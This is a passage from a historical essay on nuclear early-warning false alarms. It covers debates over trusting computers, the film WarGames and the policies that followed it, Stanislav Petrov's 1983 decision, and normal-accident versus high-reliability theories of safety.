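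Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, objected that Smith's conclusion was too broad. A program that finds the largest common factor of two numbers involves only mathematics, so there is no gap between its model and the world. Ladkin also denied that leaving things out makes a description inaccurate. If he says his jacket is red, leaving out its size doesn't make the statement less true. This is a good answer to the claim that every model distorts the world, but it doesn't exempt warning systems from Smith's conclusion. Ladkin himself gave them as an example where nobody can establish precisely that the requirements match what people want.

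### People use models too

The most serious difficulty for CPSR is that people also act on incomplete models. An officer who sees only the computer's conclusion has little basis for correcting it. Smith accepted this, writing that we should be uneasy about a plan for a machine to decide within seconds to annihilate Europe, and uneasy for very similar reasons about requiring a person to decide as quickly. An argument for relying on people instead of machines has to show that people fail in different ways.

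Smith did suggest that people differ from programs in that we expect people to notice when their instructions no longer fit the situation, while a program usually just applies its rule. A court-martial, for example, can punish a soldier for obeying an order to murder civilians. Borning similarly wrote that a computer typically gives no sign that it has gone beyond what it can handle. The officers of June 1980 noticed that their screens made no sense. But designers who know about a warning sign like contradictory screens can program a computer to check for it.

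So a good overall record does not show that officers add protection. Suppose a system produces ten false alarms, nine of them absurd and one that looks exactly like a real attack. Officers who reject the nine and believe the tenth are right 90 percent of the time, but a computer with a few sensible checks would do just as well. Officers add protection only if they reject false alarms that such a computer would accept. In November 1979, officers rejected a realistic false alarm by comparing the display with direct sensor data, but a computer could have made that comparison.

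Smith thought the artificial intelligence of 1985 was nowhere near having human responsibility, though he didn't argue that a machine could never have it. He expected that even a responsible machine would sometimes be wrong, as responsible people are.

Since neither people nor machines can reliably recognize every false alarm, Smith suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down. Borning discussed Bruce Blair's proposal for "no immediate second use," under which the United States would wait 24 hours after a Soviet attack before striking back. By then a false alarm would be obvious, because no warheads would have landed. The missiles on submarines could survive the wait, but it was much less certain that anyone could still send the submarines an order.

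## What did the film WarGames change?

*WarGames*, a Hollywood thriller written by Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes and directed by John Badham, brought the idea of automatic launch to millions of people in 1983, two years before Smith and Parnas made their cases. It earned almost $80 million, according to Mandel's *Is this a game, or is it real?* (2021), an essay on the film and computer games. The film opened in the United States on 3 June, and President Reagan watched it the next day and asked the military whether something like it could happen. He signed a directive on computer security in September 1984 and a law against computer crime that October. Both dealt with people who break into computers and did not change who could launch nuclear weapons.

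### Officers who won't turn the key

In the opening scene, two officers in an underground launch center receive an order to fire. They can't tell whether it is real, a drill or a fault. The senior officer takes his hand off his key, and the junior one points a gun at him and shouts at him to turn it. The order turns out to be a drill, and officers elsewhere also failed to launch. At NORAD, computer specialist John McKittrick proposes taking people "out of the loop" by replacing the crews with a computer, the WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), which runs simulated nuclear wars all day to improve its score.

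Under McKittrick's plan, the president would still decide whether to go to war and the computer would carry out the attack, so the plan stops short of letting a machine decide to launch. But it removes the last people who could refuse a mistaken order. The officer who refuses to launch can't know whether he is preventing a mistaken strike or failing to respond to a real attack. Colonel Grady faces the same problem in *Fail-Safe* and obeys his training.

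In WarGames, people recognize a false alarm, but the computer's own conclusion prevents the war. David Lightman, a high-school student looking for unreleased games, reaches NORAD's WOPR computer by telephone, guesses its password and chooses "Global Thermonuclear War." The computer simulates a Soviet attack, which NORAD's officers take for a real one. Stephen Falken, who designed the program, persuades the general in command to ride out the attack, and no missiles land. The computer then tries to launch real missiles on its own by guessing the launch code. David makes it play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It simulates every nuclear war it can, finds no winner, and stops trying to launch.

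The middle of the plot closely resembles the false alarm of 9 November 1979.

| | November 1979 | *WarGames* |
|---|---|---|
| How the simulated attack reached NORAD's screens | During software tests, in a way nobody fully explained | A teenager started it by telephone |
| Why officers rejected it | The satellites and radars had detected nothing | Falken's argument, and then the lack of explosions |
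| What the computer could do next | Send more false warnings | Launch missiles, if it guessed the code |

Falken argues that Soviet leaders would not launch an unprovoked attack that was certain to get their own country destroyed. Like Slemon's question about Khrushchev in the popular story of the 1960 alarm, his argument concerns the enemy's reasons rather than the data on the screen. It is risky because a general who reasoned this way would also dismiss a real surprise attack.

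### A hacker, a computer scientist and a general

In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, Lasker remembers starting from a television documentary about the physicist Stephen Hawking, which gave him the idea of a brilliant young protégé. He does not name the 1979 alarm as a source. He dates most of the research to 1979, but some of it must have come later, because General Hartinger, whom he met at NORAD, took command there in January 1980, less than two months after the alarm.

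The writers' most important adviser was Willis Ware, the head of RAND's computer science department. In 1967 Ware had warned that once a computer network accepted connections from unprotected places, anyone with the right skills could get in and take secret files. Lasker and Parkes asked him whether a hacker could really telephone NORAD's computer. Ware told them that it was supposed to be closed to outside lines, but that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home on weekends (Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*). David's technique of dialing one number after another until a computer answers came from real hackers. One of them, David Scott Lewis, says the writers based the character mostly on him.

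Ware had helped design software for NORAD, so he may well have been right. But an intruder could not have launched any missiles, because NORAD's computers did not control them. At worst, an intruder could plausibly have created a false alarm like the one in 1979 or hidden a real attack.

Lasker and Parkes also toured NORAD, and Hartinger invited them for a drink. As Lasker tells it, the general loved the film's message about keeping people in the loop and complained that the Pentagon was always pressing him to remove them so NORAD could move faster. He said there had been some false alarms, but he slept well knowing he was in charge. The general in the film, whom the writers modeled on Hartinger, says something very similar about the men in the missile silos. Lasker may have borrowed the line, or he may now remember the meeting partly through his own script.

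If Hartinger did say this, he may have meant pressure to make NORAD's assessments of attacks more automatic. A president would still have made the decision, but without an experienced officer's opinion of whether the warning was real.

### Reagan's question

After the film opened, every major American news organization asked officials whether its plot could happen, according to the scholar Stephanie Schulte, whom Mandel cites. Lasker, whose parents were old friends of the Reagans, arranged with Nancy Reagan for a screening at Camp David, the presidential retreat, on 4 June. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was there, told MEL Magazine that she broke the silence afterward by asking, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor said yes, but he was referring to the scene in which David uses the ring from a soda can to work a pay phone, which the doctor had done himself.

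Four days later, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his notes, described the film's plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him "the problem is much worse than you think." Kaplan reconstructed this from interviews and papers in the Reagan Library. The Washington Post's Lou Cannon also wrote about the briefing, according to Movie Mom's *Wired’s 25th Anniversary Tribute to ‘Wargames’* (2008).

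Vessey's answer to the president, "Much worse than you think," was about spying, not the risk that a computer might start a nuclear war. The question was broader. The film's plot contains a break-in, a false alarm and a computer that tries to start a war, and Weinberg thought Nancy Reagan was asking how a computer malfunction could nearly cause a nuclear disaster. Vessey's staff gave the president's question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham, a former NSA analyst, knew that the agency had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and he concluded that those countries could one day do the same to American ones.

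### A directive about intruders

On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). The directive calls government computers and communications "highly susceptible to interception" and unauthorized access. It made the defense secretary responsible for protecting systems that carried classified or other sensitive information. The NSA's director became "national manager," with power to examine government systems for weaknesses and approve security standards. The government would also encourage private companies to protect sensitive data.

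The directive's published text does not mention missile warning, nuclear weapons or launch orders. Better security might have made it harder to break into NORAD, but it would not have prevented false alarms caused by a failed chip or by radar picking up the moon. Kaplan calls the directive classified, although the White House's official copy is labeled "unclassified." Censors removed at least one paragraph, so part of it was probably secret.

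The film's role in causing the directive is less certain than the usual story suggests. NSDD-145 replaced a Carter directive on protecting telecommunications, and officials were already circulating a draft in September 1983 (*National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security*, 1983). In a note attached to the draft, a CIA official wrote that a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite Carter's policy. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after the screening, and worked from a draft by the NSA. The official called the addition of computers a significant change and the NSA's role controversial, but did not mention the film.

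That timing fits Kaplan's account, in which Reagan's question led to the studies that produced the directive. It also fits an ordinary revision of an old policy, or a response to real break-ins in the news that summer. The film may explain why officials added computers, but the CIA note doesn't establish that.

The NSA soon lost its new powers. Representative Jack Brooks, who had led the investigation of NORAD's computers, objected to giving them to an agency barred from spying on Americans, and he sponsored a law that overrode the directive. MEL Magazine's claim that the directive's main committee never formed is doubtful, because the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) came out under the directive two years after Reagan signed it. President Bush signed a revised version of the directive in July 1990, which the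 National Security Council (1992) partly released.

### Congress watches a clip

Computer crime was on Congress's agenda before *WarGames*. The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing held in September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened. But the film gave politicians a familiar example. On 14 July 1983, Representative Ron Wyden told colleagues that anyone who had seen it "knows that infiltration of computer systems is no game at all" (House Committee on Small Business' *Small Business Computer Crime Prevention Act* (1983)). His bill proposed a task force and advice for small businesses.

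On 26 September, another House subcommittee watched a clip from the film. Its first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s, a group of Wisconsin hackers. The group had broken into a computer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and created an account named "Joshua," after the password in *WarGames*, so that they could return. When a member of the subcommittee asked Patrick when he had first questioned the ethics of this, he answered, "Once the FBI knocked at my door." The subcommittee's account of the hearings is the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984).

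The real break-in took less ingenuity than David's in the film. David works out the password, Joshua, by researching the life of the program's designer, whose dead son had that name. The 414s used a password that was printed in the computer manufacturer's manual and that nobody at Los Alamos had changed. Patrick said a computer might need more than ten years to find a long, unknown password. Ware, who testified in October, recommended disconnecting anyone who entered three or five wrong passwords.

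Either precaution would have kept the WOPR from finding the launch code at the end of the film. The code has ten characters, each a letter or a digit, so there are about 3.7 quadrillion (36¹⁰) possible codes. At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take about 116 years. The WOPR needs only minutes because it can confirm each character separately. It could try A in all ten places, then B, and so on, and have the whole code after at most 36 guesses.

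The subcommittee's nine findings covered matters such as training, research and the certification of equipment, and none concerned missile warning or nuclear weapons. It also thought the media paid too much attention to hackers, because employees with authorized access were the greatest threat.

According to *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2020), the 1984 House report on the computer-crime bill cited *WarGames*. Reagan signed the bill that October, making it a crime to break into a computer for national security secrets or financial information, or to break into a government computer and use or change what was there. In 1986 Congress broadened the law into what is still the main federal law against hacking. Berris notes that many accounts trace the law to the film, but that Congress had been interested in computer crime since at least the 1970s. The film probably helped the bill pass, though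 Congress might well have passed one without it.

### The computer people remembered

The film's reviewers paid more attention to the machine than to the telephone lines. Roger Ebert wrote that computers "will follow their programs to illogical conclusions," and took the film's message to be that sooner or later one of them would kill us all (*Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 7*, a blog post about a 1980s television series). Smith later made the same point more carefully.

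Critics of nuclear policy soon used the film to introduce actual false alarms. Campbell (1985), in *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts*, begins with the film's officer, who has five minutes to decide whether to believe his screens. He trusts his own judgment and does not launch. Campbell admits that the film is farfetched in places, and his summary leaves out the computer's own attempt to launch. He then lists real alarms, including one in November 1979 that he attributes to a technician who loaded the wrong tape.

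Campbell also gives figures relevant to the film's opening. In the mid-1970s, the Pentagon each year removed about 5,000 of the roughly 115,000 people with nuclear duties, or more than 4 percent, for reasons such as drug abuse and negligence. He thinks these removals make it tempting to replace people with computers, which do not drink or get bored, but he argues that complex computer systems fail too. His figures do not show how many officers would refuse to turn a key.

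Admirers credit the film with making nuclear war less likely. Lewis told MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw it, the government put more people in the loop and both superpowers took systems offline. But neither the directive nor the computer-crime law required more human control over nuclear weapons. Weinberg says Reagan had formed his views on nuclear weapons long before he saw the film, which reinforced his wish to be rid of them. There is a stronger case that the film gave the public a lasting picture of machine launch, in a computer that cannot tell a simulated war from a real one.

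## What happened in the Soviet warning center on 26 September 1983?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was right, and many people now call him the man who saved the world, though the evidence that he prevented a war is much weaker than the evidence that he judged the alarm correctly.

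### Looking for flames against dark space

Soviet radars could not detect a missile from the United States until it rose above the horizon, which left about 15 minutes' warning. The reports that night came from Oko, a satellite system meant to detect the launch itself and extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, used physics, the satellites' orbits and public information to work out how Oko operated, without access to secret documents.

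The Soviet warning satellites watched only the American missile fields, and viewed them from the side, while each American satellite looked down on almost half the earth. The Soviet satellites followed long, narrow 12-hour orbits with a low point under 1,200 kilometers from the earth. Once a day, each satellite reached its high point over northern Europe. Satellites move slowest when they are farthest from the earth, so each could watch for hours before another took over. Forden and colleagues put the high point at 32,000 kilometers, but a 12-hour orbit with that low point has to reach about 39,000. The larger figure fits Forden's description of the orbit as extending nearly a tenth of the way to the moon.

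From the high point of its orbit, a satellite saw the missile fields near the edge of the earth's disk. A missile that had climbed five or ten miles would stand out against black space, whereas a satellite looking straight down would see it against sunlit clouds and snow. The sensors probably also detected only narrow bands of infrared light, at about 2.7 or 4.3 micrometers. Carbon dioxide absorbs light in both bands, and water vapor absorbs it in the first. Sunlight reflected from low clouds had to pass through a lot of air to reach the satellite, so these gases absorbed most of it. A missile's exhaust contains the same gases, but they are hot and glow brightly at these wavelengths.

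The design gave up some warning time to reduce false alarms. At 2.7 micrometers, the air would hide a missile until it reached an altitude of 10 to 15 kilometers, and at 4.3 micrometers, until it reached 30 to 40 kilometers. Oko would therefore miss roughly the first minute of flight.

### Sunlight on high clouds

The satellite on watch that night, Cosmos 1382, was near the highest point of its orbit. Forden and colleagues think there were scattered clouds high above Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana. At that height, little air was left to absorb the light they reflected. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one satellite. Near the equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors. The shallow viewing angle, which was supposed to suppress reflections, would then have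 made this one much stronger. As different clouds reflected the sunlight, the computer reported one launch after another.

Forden and colleagues describe the sun as directly behind Malmstrom on a straight line from the satellite, which can't be literally true. It was early afternoon in Montana and the sun was about 40 degrees above the horizon, but the satellite's line of sight grazed the ground there and so pointed close to the horizon. A strong reflection only needs the sun to be on the far side of the clouds at a suitable angle, though, so the explanation may still be right.

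They call the explanation a guess, although later accounts usually present it as fact. The other evidence comes from the memoirs of Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-warning forces. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) cites him for the findings of an official commission, which reportedly blamed software that misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. This finding is consistent with sunlit clouds but does not establish where the clouds were.

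To guard against false alarms, American satellites also compared each flash with scans made ten seconds earlier and later, because a missile would have moved in that time and most natural flashes would not. The Soviet computers that processed the data on the ground could in principle have used a similar filter, but it is unclear whether they did.

Like Thule's radar in 1960, Oko was new. The Soviet Union had formally accepted it for service in December 1982, and Forden thinks the alignment on 26 September 1983 may have been the first while the system was operating. Engineers later changed the software. From about 1984, another satellite watched the same missile fields from above the eastern Atlantic, so that a reflection would not dazzle both satellites at once. This met only part of the requirement for dual phenomenology, since both satellites detected infrared light.

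### Five launches

Petrov was an engineer who spent most of his time improving Oko's software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He also worked regular 12-hour shifts at its command center, Serpukhov-15.

In *Stanislav Petrov*, a 2013 BBC interview, Petrov remembered a howling siren and a red screen with the word "launch" on it. The computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest." He sat still for a few seconds. A minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, and then for a third, a fourth and a fifth. The screen changed from "launch" to "missile strike."

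Petrov told the Associated Press that his team was close to panic (*Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*, Macau Daily Times, 2015). The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But Oko also sent the operators a picture from its sensors, and they could not see any missiles in it. Petrov phoned the higher command center and reported a false alarm.

Petrov made up his mind less than five minutes after the alarm began, largely by guessing. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), a Canadian peace magazine's partial reprint of the 2000 article, includes this detail and adds quotations from his interview with David Hoffman of the Washington Post. Petrov then waited, and after 23 minutes he realized that nothing had happened. He later put the odds that he was right at 50-50.

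Accounts disagree about whether Petrov reported the alarm. The BBC's reporter writes that Petrov decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but in the same article Petrov describes telephoning them. Forden quotes him as refusing to pass the alert on. In Podvig's reconstruction, the computer had already sent the alarm to the next command center automatically, and it apparently reached the General Staff, the top military command. Petrov therefore could not have kept the alarm from his superiors and could only tell them whether he believed it.

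### Why he did not believe it

Petrov gave different reasons in different interviews, and some of them would have been more useful than others in the first five minutes.

| Petrov's reason | How much it could tell him at the time |
|---|---|
| An American attack would involve hundreds of missiles | Strong evidence against an all-out attack, weaker against a small one |
| Oko was new and had known flaws | A reason to doubt any alarm, including a true one |
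| Operators saw no missiles in the picture | Direct evidence, but from the same satellite system |
| The warning had passed all 28 or 29 of the computer's checks | Suspicious only to someone who knew how hard that was |
| An attack without a preceding crisis was unlikely | Useful, but less reassuring in a tense year |
| Ground radar had not confirmed the launches | Almost nothing |

Many accounts mention that radar did not confirm the attack, including those of RFE/RL, the American-backed broadcaster, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016). But the radars gave only 15 minutes' warning of a 30-minute flight, so they could not have detected real missiles by the time Petrov telephoned. The lack of a detection became evidence of a false alarm only later, during his 23-minute wait. The published interviews date from at least 15 years after the event, so he may have combined what he knew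 when he made the call with what he learned afterward.

The small number of missiles gave Petrov a better reason to doubt the alarm. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he told an interviewer. But this rule is not safe in every case. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a single research rocket launched from Norway. It set off an alarm partly because its path fit a different kind of attack, in which one American submarine missile exploding high above the earth could blind the radars before the main strike arrived. Forden also points out that clouds might have produced hundreds of false launches in 1983, which would have removed Petrov's best reason for doubt.

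A programmer could have programmed Oko to treat five missiles as doubtful, but Petrov's distrust of the software, which came from working on it, would have been harder to program. The computer could count the checks a signal had passed, but it could not allow for a mistake that all the checks shared.

Petrov believed that another officer would have confirmed the attack. He told the BBC that he was the only one on his team with a civilian education, and that the others had learned to give and obey orders. An incident from the mid-1970s suggests he may have underestimated them. A technical fault sent about 30 command centers of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that the staff at all but one recognized the order as a mistake and ignored it.

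### From Petrov's telephone to a launch order

Podvig has reconstructed the steps that would have had to follow before the Soviet Union launched anything:

1. The satellite center reports to the command post of the early-warning army.
2. That post adds its own assessment and informs the Air Defense Forces.
3. The Air Defense Forces warn the General Staff.
4. If the warning seems valid, the General Staff's duty officer sets up a conference call with the leaders, probably the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.
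5. The leaders may issue a "preliminary command," which enables the forces to receive a launch order. In peacetime, the equipment physically cannot carry one out.
6. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
7. The leaders decide whether to launch.

Under this procedure, the worst likely result of a mistaken report from Petrov was the preliminary command. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig says in Korducki (2025), *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*.

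Soviet planners had considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. The country had no radars close to the United States, and leaders who insisted on confirming a satellite's warning by radar would still have had only about 15 minutes. The planners also thought they could wait and retaliate after an attack. Podvig cites one Soviet document in which only about 15 percent of the mobile missile launchers were assumed to survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

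Earlier false alarms support his view that officers higher up would probably have caught the error. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the Soviet Far East was demonstrating his equipment to a senior party official. He ran the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and it showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command center cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed missiles were due to land, and nobody began the launch procedure. In March 1979, another Soviet computer treated the path of an American missile used for calibration as a real attack, and again nobody began the launch procedure.

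The Russian government took a similar position in 2006, when Petrov received an award at the United Nations. Its UN mission denied that one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, and stated that neither country would even consider using nuclear weapons on "data from a single source or a system." The mission had an obvious interest in saying so, and its statement does not rule out a launch on warning if radars and satellites agreed. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on the Russian nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leaders would have waited for the radars. In Podvig's account, they would have waited for explosions.

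Podvig helped write the 2000 article, which called the incident "all but disastrous" and left open what launch arrangements were in force. By 2025 he thought people had somewhat exaggerated the danger. He still praises Petrov, who did not know what would happen next, for contradicting a computer that the Soviet military was very proud of.

### What a confirmed alarm might have done

Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman launch officer, took the opposite view. He said that if the Soviet leaders had heard that an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to decide, they "would make a decision to retaliate" (quoted in Pedersen, 2006, *Cold War Hero to Visit the United States*, a press release for Petrov's UN visit).

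The events of that year make this easier to believe. In March 1983, President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced his missile defense program. On 1 September, Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. The United States was about to place Pershing II missiles in Europe. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, feared a surprise attack. Oleg Kalugin, a former head of foreign counterintelligence at the KGB, said the danger lay in the belief that "we better attack first."

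Many accounts also mention Able Archer, a NATO exercise that simulated preparations for a nuclear attack. It took place in November, so it could have mattered on the night of the alarm only if Soviet leaders were already expecting it.

Even on Podvig's account, the procedure technically allowed the leaders to order a launch on warning, and the threshold for the preliminary command was "not prohibitively high." If they had issued that command, American intelligence might have noticed Soviet forces getting ready. The United States might then have raised its own alert, which the Soviet leaders could have taken as confirmation of the attack. Schelling described this spiral, which could begin without anyone launching a missile on Oko's evidence alone.

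If Petrov had mistakenly confirmed the attack, several other safeguards would still have had to fail before a war began. The officers above him would have had to believe in a five-missile attack, and to keep believing in it after about 15 minutes, when the radars still showed nothing. The leaders would then have had to abandon their plan to wait for explosions. If, for illustration, each of these three failures had a 1 in 10 chance and they were independent, the chance of war would have been 1 in 1,000. But fear would have made all three more likely at once, so the real risk could have been considerably higher.

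Podvig found no evidence that anyone at the higher command centers was about to accept the alarm as real, or that the General Staff considered acting on it. That is reassuring, but less so than it would be for an American alarm, because the Soviet record, as he describes it, is fragmentary. There are almost no documents, and most of the information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

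### A secret until the 1990s

The Soviet military investigated the alarm and kept it secret. Petrov said that Votintsev praised him at first, but that investigators then pressed him about why he had not written everything down at the time. He received no reward and was reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook. He thought the investigators wanted a scapegoat for a system that had gone into service too early. He said in 2004 that if he had been rewarded, "someone would have had to take the rap" for the system's failure, probably including its influential designers.

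Votintsev revealed the incident in memoirs that a Russian military history journal published in 1993, so the American critics of the 1980s did not know about it. *WarGames* had opened less than four months before the alarm, and Borning, Smith and Johnson made their cases in the next few years. They had to rely on American alarms and could not cite the Soviet one, in which sunlight misled a satellite and an officer overruled it.

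The story spread quickly once Western reporters found Petrov. The Daily Mail and the BBC covered it in October 1998, the Washington Post in February 1999 and NBC in November 2000. The peace magazine that reprinted the 2000 article asked readers to send him money, because his pension was about $55 a month. An international peace group, the Association of World Citizens, gave him an award in 2004. A film about him, *The Man Who Saved the World*, opened in American theaters in 2015.

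Many retellings imply that Petrov's decision was the last safeguard. The BBC's article states that Soviet protocol was to answer an attack with a nuclear strike, but doesn't mention the other levels of command or the wait for explosions. Pedersen describes the word "Start" flashing in front of Petrov and presumes it was an order to begin a counterstrike. Other accounts translate it as "launch," a report that an American missile had taken off. In the film, Petrov talks about not wanting to be responsible for a nuclear war, but he told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about that and was trying to decide whether to believe the computer.

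Petrov said that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism, but there is much stronger evidence for his story than for the one about Slemon's question about Khrushchev in 1960. Petrov described his decision in several interviews, and the general who commanded the warning forces was the first to make the incident public.

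## Are such failures inevitable, or do the near misses show that safeguards work?

After the NORAD alarms, Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would stop them from getting out of control, according to the National Security Archive. Social scientists soon debated both parts of this claim. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, held that some technologies will have accidents no matter how carefully people design and run them. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied how some organizations did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. Scott Sagan then tested both theories against the records of the American nuclear forces.

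### Accidents that nobody can design out

Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1984) describes how the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be next to the pump room. Oil seeped in, grew thinner in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil. When trained firefighters arrived and opened a door, they heard explosions and retreated, thinking the oil was still giving off explosive gas. The noise came from three small gas tanks just inside the door, which had burst in the heat.

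Perrow used the term interactive complexity for systems whose parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and where the people in charge can't see what is happening until later. They may still recover if they have time to investigate and improvise. But in a tightly coupled system, the steps follow quickly in a fixed order, there is only one way to do the job, and there is little spare time, equipment or staff. The only remedies are the ones somebody designed beforehand.

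Perrow thought that small failures in a complex and tightly coupled system will eventually combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

The usual response to an accident is to add an alarm or a backup. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Perrow imagines designers doing this after a fire and doubts that it will end the problem, because the new devices can also fail and interact with everything else. This has happened. A short circuit in a safety device drained the power of a Ranger spacecraft before it reached the moon. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

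### Perrow's milder view of missile warning

Perrow classed military early warning with nuclear plants as both complex and tightly coupled, but he did not treat it as the worst case. He thought its officers had probably worked out their responses quite well because they handled so many false warnings, and that the alarm of November 1979 supported this view.

He also cited the warning system as an example of independent sensors that let operators check an alarm, according to software developer Dan Bricklin's summary, which iang (2004) reposted in *Normal Accident Theory*. In Bricklin's summary, officers suspected within two minutes that the 1979 warning was false and were certain after six. Preparing a counterstrike against a submarine attack would have taken ten minutes, which left a margin of only four.

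The command posts held more than 3,800 conferences in the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater counted. These gave the officers practice in recognizing that there was no attack, but nobody had ever had to recognize a real one.

### Organizations that rarely fail

The Berkeley group began by studying the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, according to *Organizing for Reliability*, a later account by one of the group's founders. *The beginnings of HRO research*, a history of research on high-reliability organizations (HROs), lists electric grids instead of the plant.

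For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts went to sea on aircraft carriers. They expected a rigid hierarchy that followed written procedures strictly, and were surprised by how flexibly the crews worked day to day. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck who saw a danger could stop flight operations without asking a superior.

In high-reliability theory, such records have four main causes. Leaders make both safety and performance priorities, and everyone in the organization agrees with them. Backups cover for parts and people that fail. Constant training gives people the habits and judgment to handle the unexpected on their own. The organization also changes its procedures after studying its accidents and near misses.

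The third feature addresses a problem that Perrow thought had no solution. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to make their own diagnosis, while tightly coupled systems need everyone to follow orders immediately. Perrow wrote that "we could not find a way to have both," but the carrier crews seemed to manage it.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that the Berkeley group had chosen systems with plenty of slack. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and divide the sky into sectors so that trouble in one does not spread. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather. Results were worse in combat, as when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. So the good safety records seem to support Perrow's view that slack prevents accidents.

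They also point out that La Porte's organizations knew almost everything technical about their own work. NORAD lacked such complete knowledge and was still testing its computers when the 1979 alarm occurred.

### Three radars facing Cuba

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan (1993) looked for cases where the two theories led him to expect different outcomes, then searched military archives to see what had happened. One case was a warning system, code-named Falling Leaves, that the Air Force improvised during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. The big BMEWS radars faced north, and no system was in place to detect missiles from Cuba, so the Air Force turned three other radars toward the island: those at Moorestown, New Jersey; Laredo, Texas; and Thomasville, Alabama.

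Sagan found at least three false warnings in the radar sites' logbooks, unit histories and interviews. The official reports on the project mentioned no serious false warnings and recommended setting the system up again in any future crisis. If he had relied on those reports alone, high-reliability theory would have looked right. Kelly (2012) quotes long passages from Sagan's account in *Operation Falling Leaves*.

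The first came on 26 October, when the Air Force fired a Titan II missile from Florida in a routine test. The Pentagon had already postponed a launch that would have passed over Cuba, in case Soviet or Cuban forces mistook it for an attack. Apparently nobody had thought about the new American radars. Moorestown's operators, who expected five minutes' warning at most, saw a missile appear on their screens. No second radar was ready to help them, but after a few tense minutes they saw that the missile was flying southeast and would not land in the United States. An officer flew to Florida to arrange advance notice of launches, and test launches apparently caused no more alarms.

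Kelly writes that the mistake could have started a nuclear exchange and that the Air Force postponed all such tests for the rest of the crisis. Sagan is more restrained in the passages Kelly quotes. He reports that the tests continued, and he thought it was good news that one radar had been enough to identify the missile and that the Air Force had learned so quickly.

Two days later, operators at Moorestown told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida, and a second look at the data seemed to confirm it. NORAD realized the warning was false when the expected explosion did not happen. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a satellite had come over the horizon while operators were running a test tape of an attack from Cuba. The office that normally sent notice of passing satellites had been given other work because of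 the crisis, according to a list of mishaps from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation.

This fits Perrow's idea of an accident much better than a single broken part does. The tape, the satellite, the missing notice and the lack of a second radar were each minor, but together they produced a warning that the operators could not recognize as false.

Later that day, the new radar at Laredo, which the Air Force had added as a backup, caused a false alarm when it misidentified a satellite as two missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown, which it trusted more.

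Whether a backup helps depends on which error it is meant to prevent. Suppose each of three radars misses 10 percent of attacks and gives one false alarm a year, independently of the others.

| When the alarm sounds | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Only one radar, on its own report | 10 percent | One a year |
| Three radars, when any one reports | 0.1 percent | Three a year |
| Three radars, when all must agree | 27 percent | Almost none |

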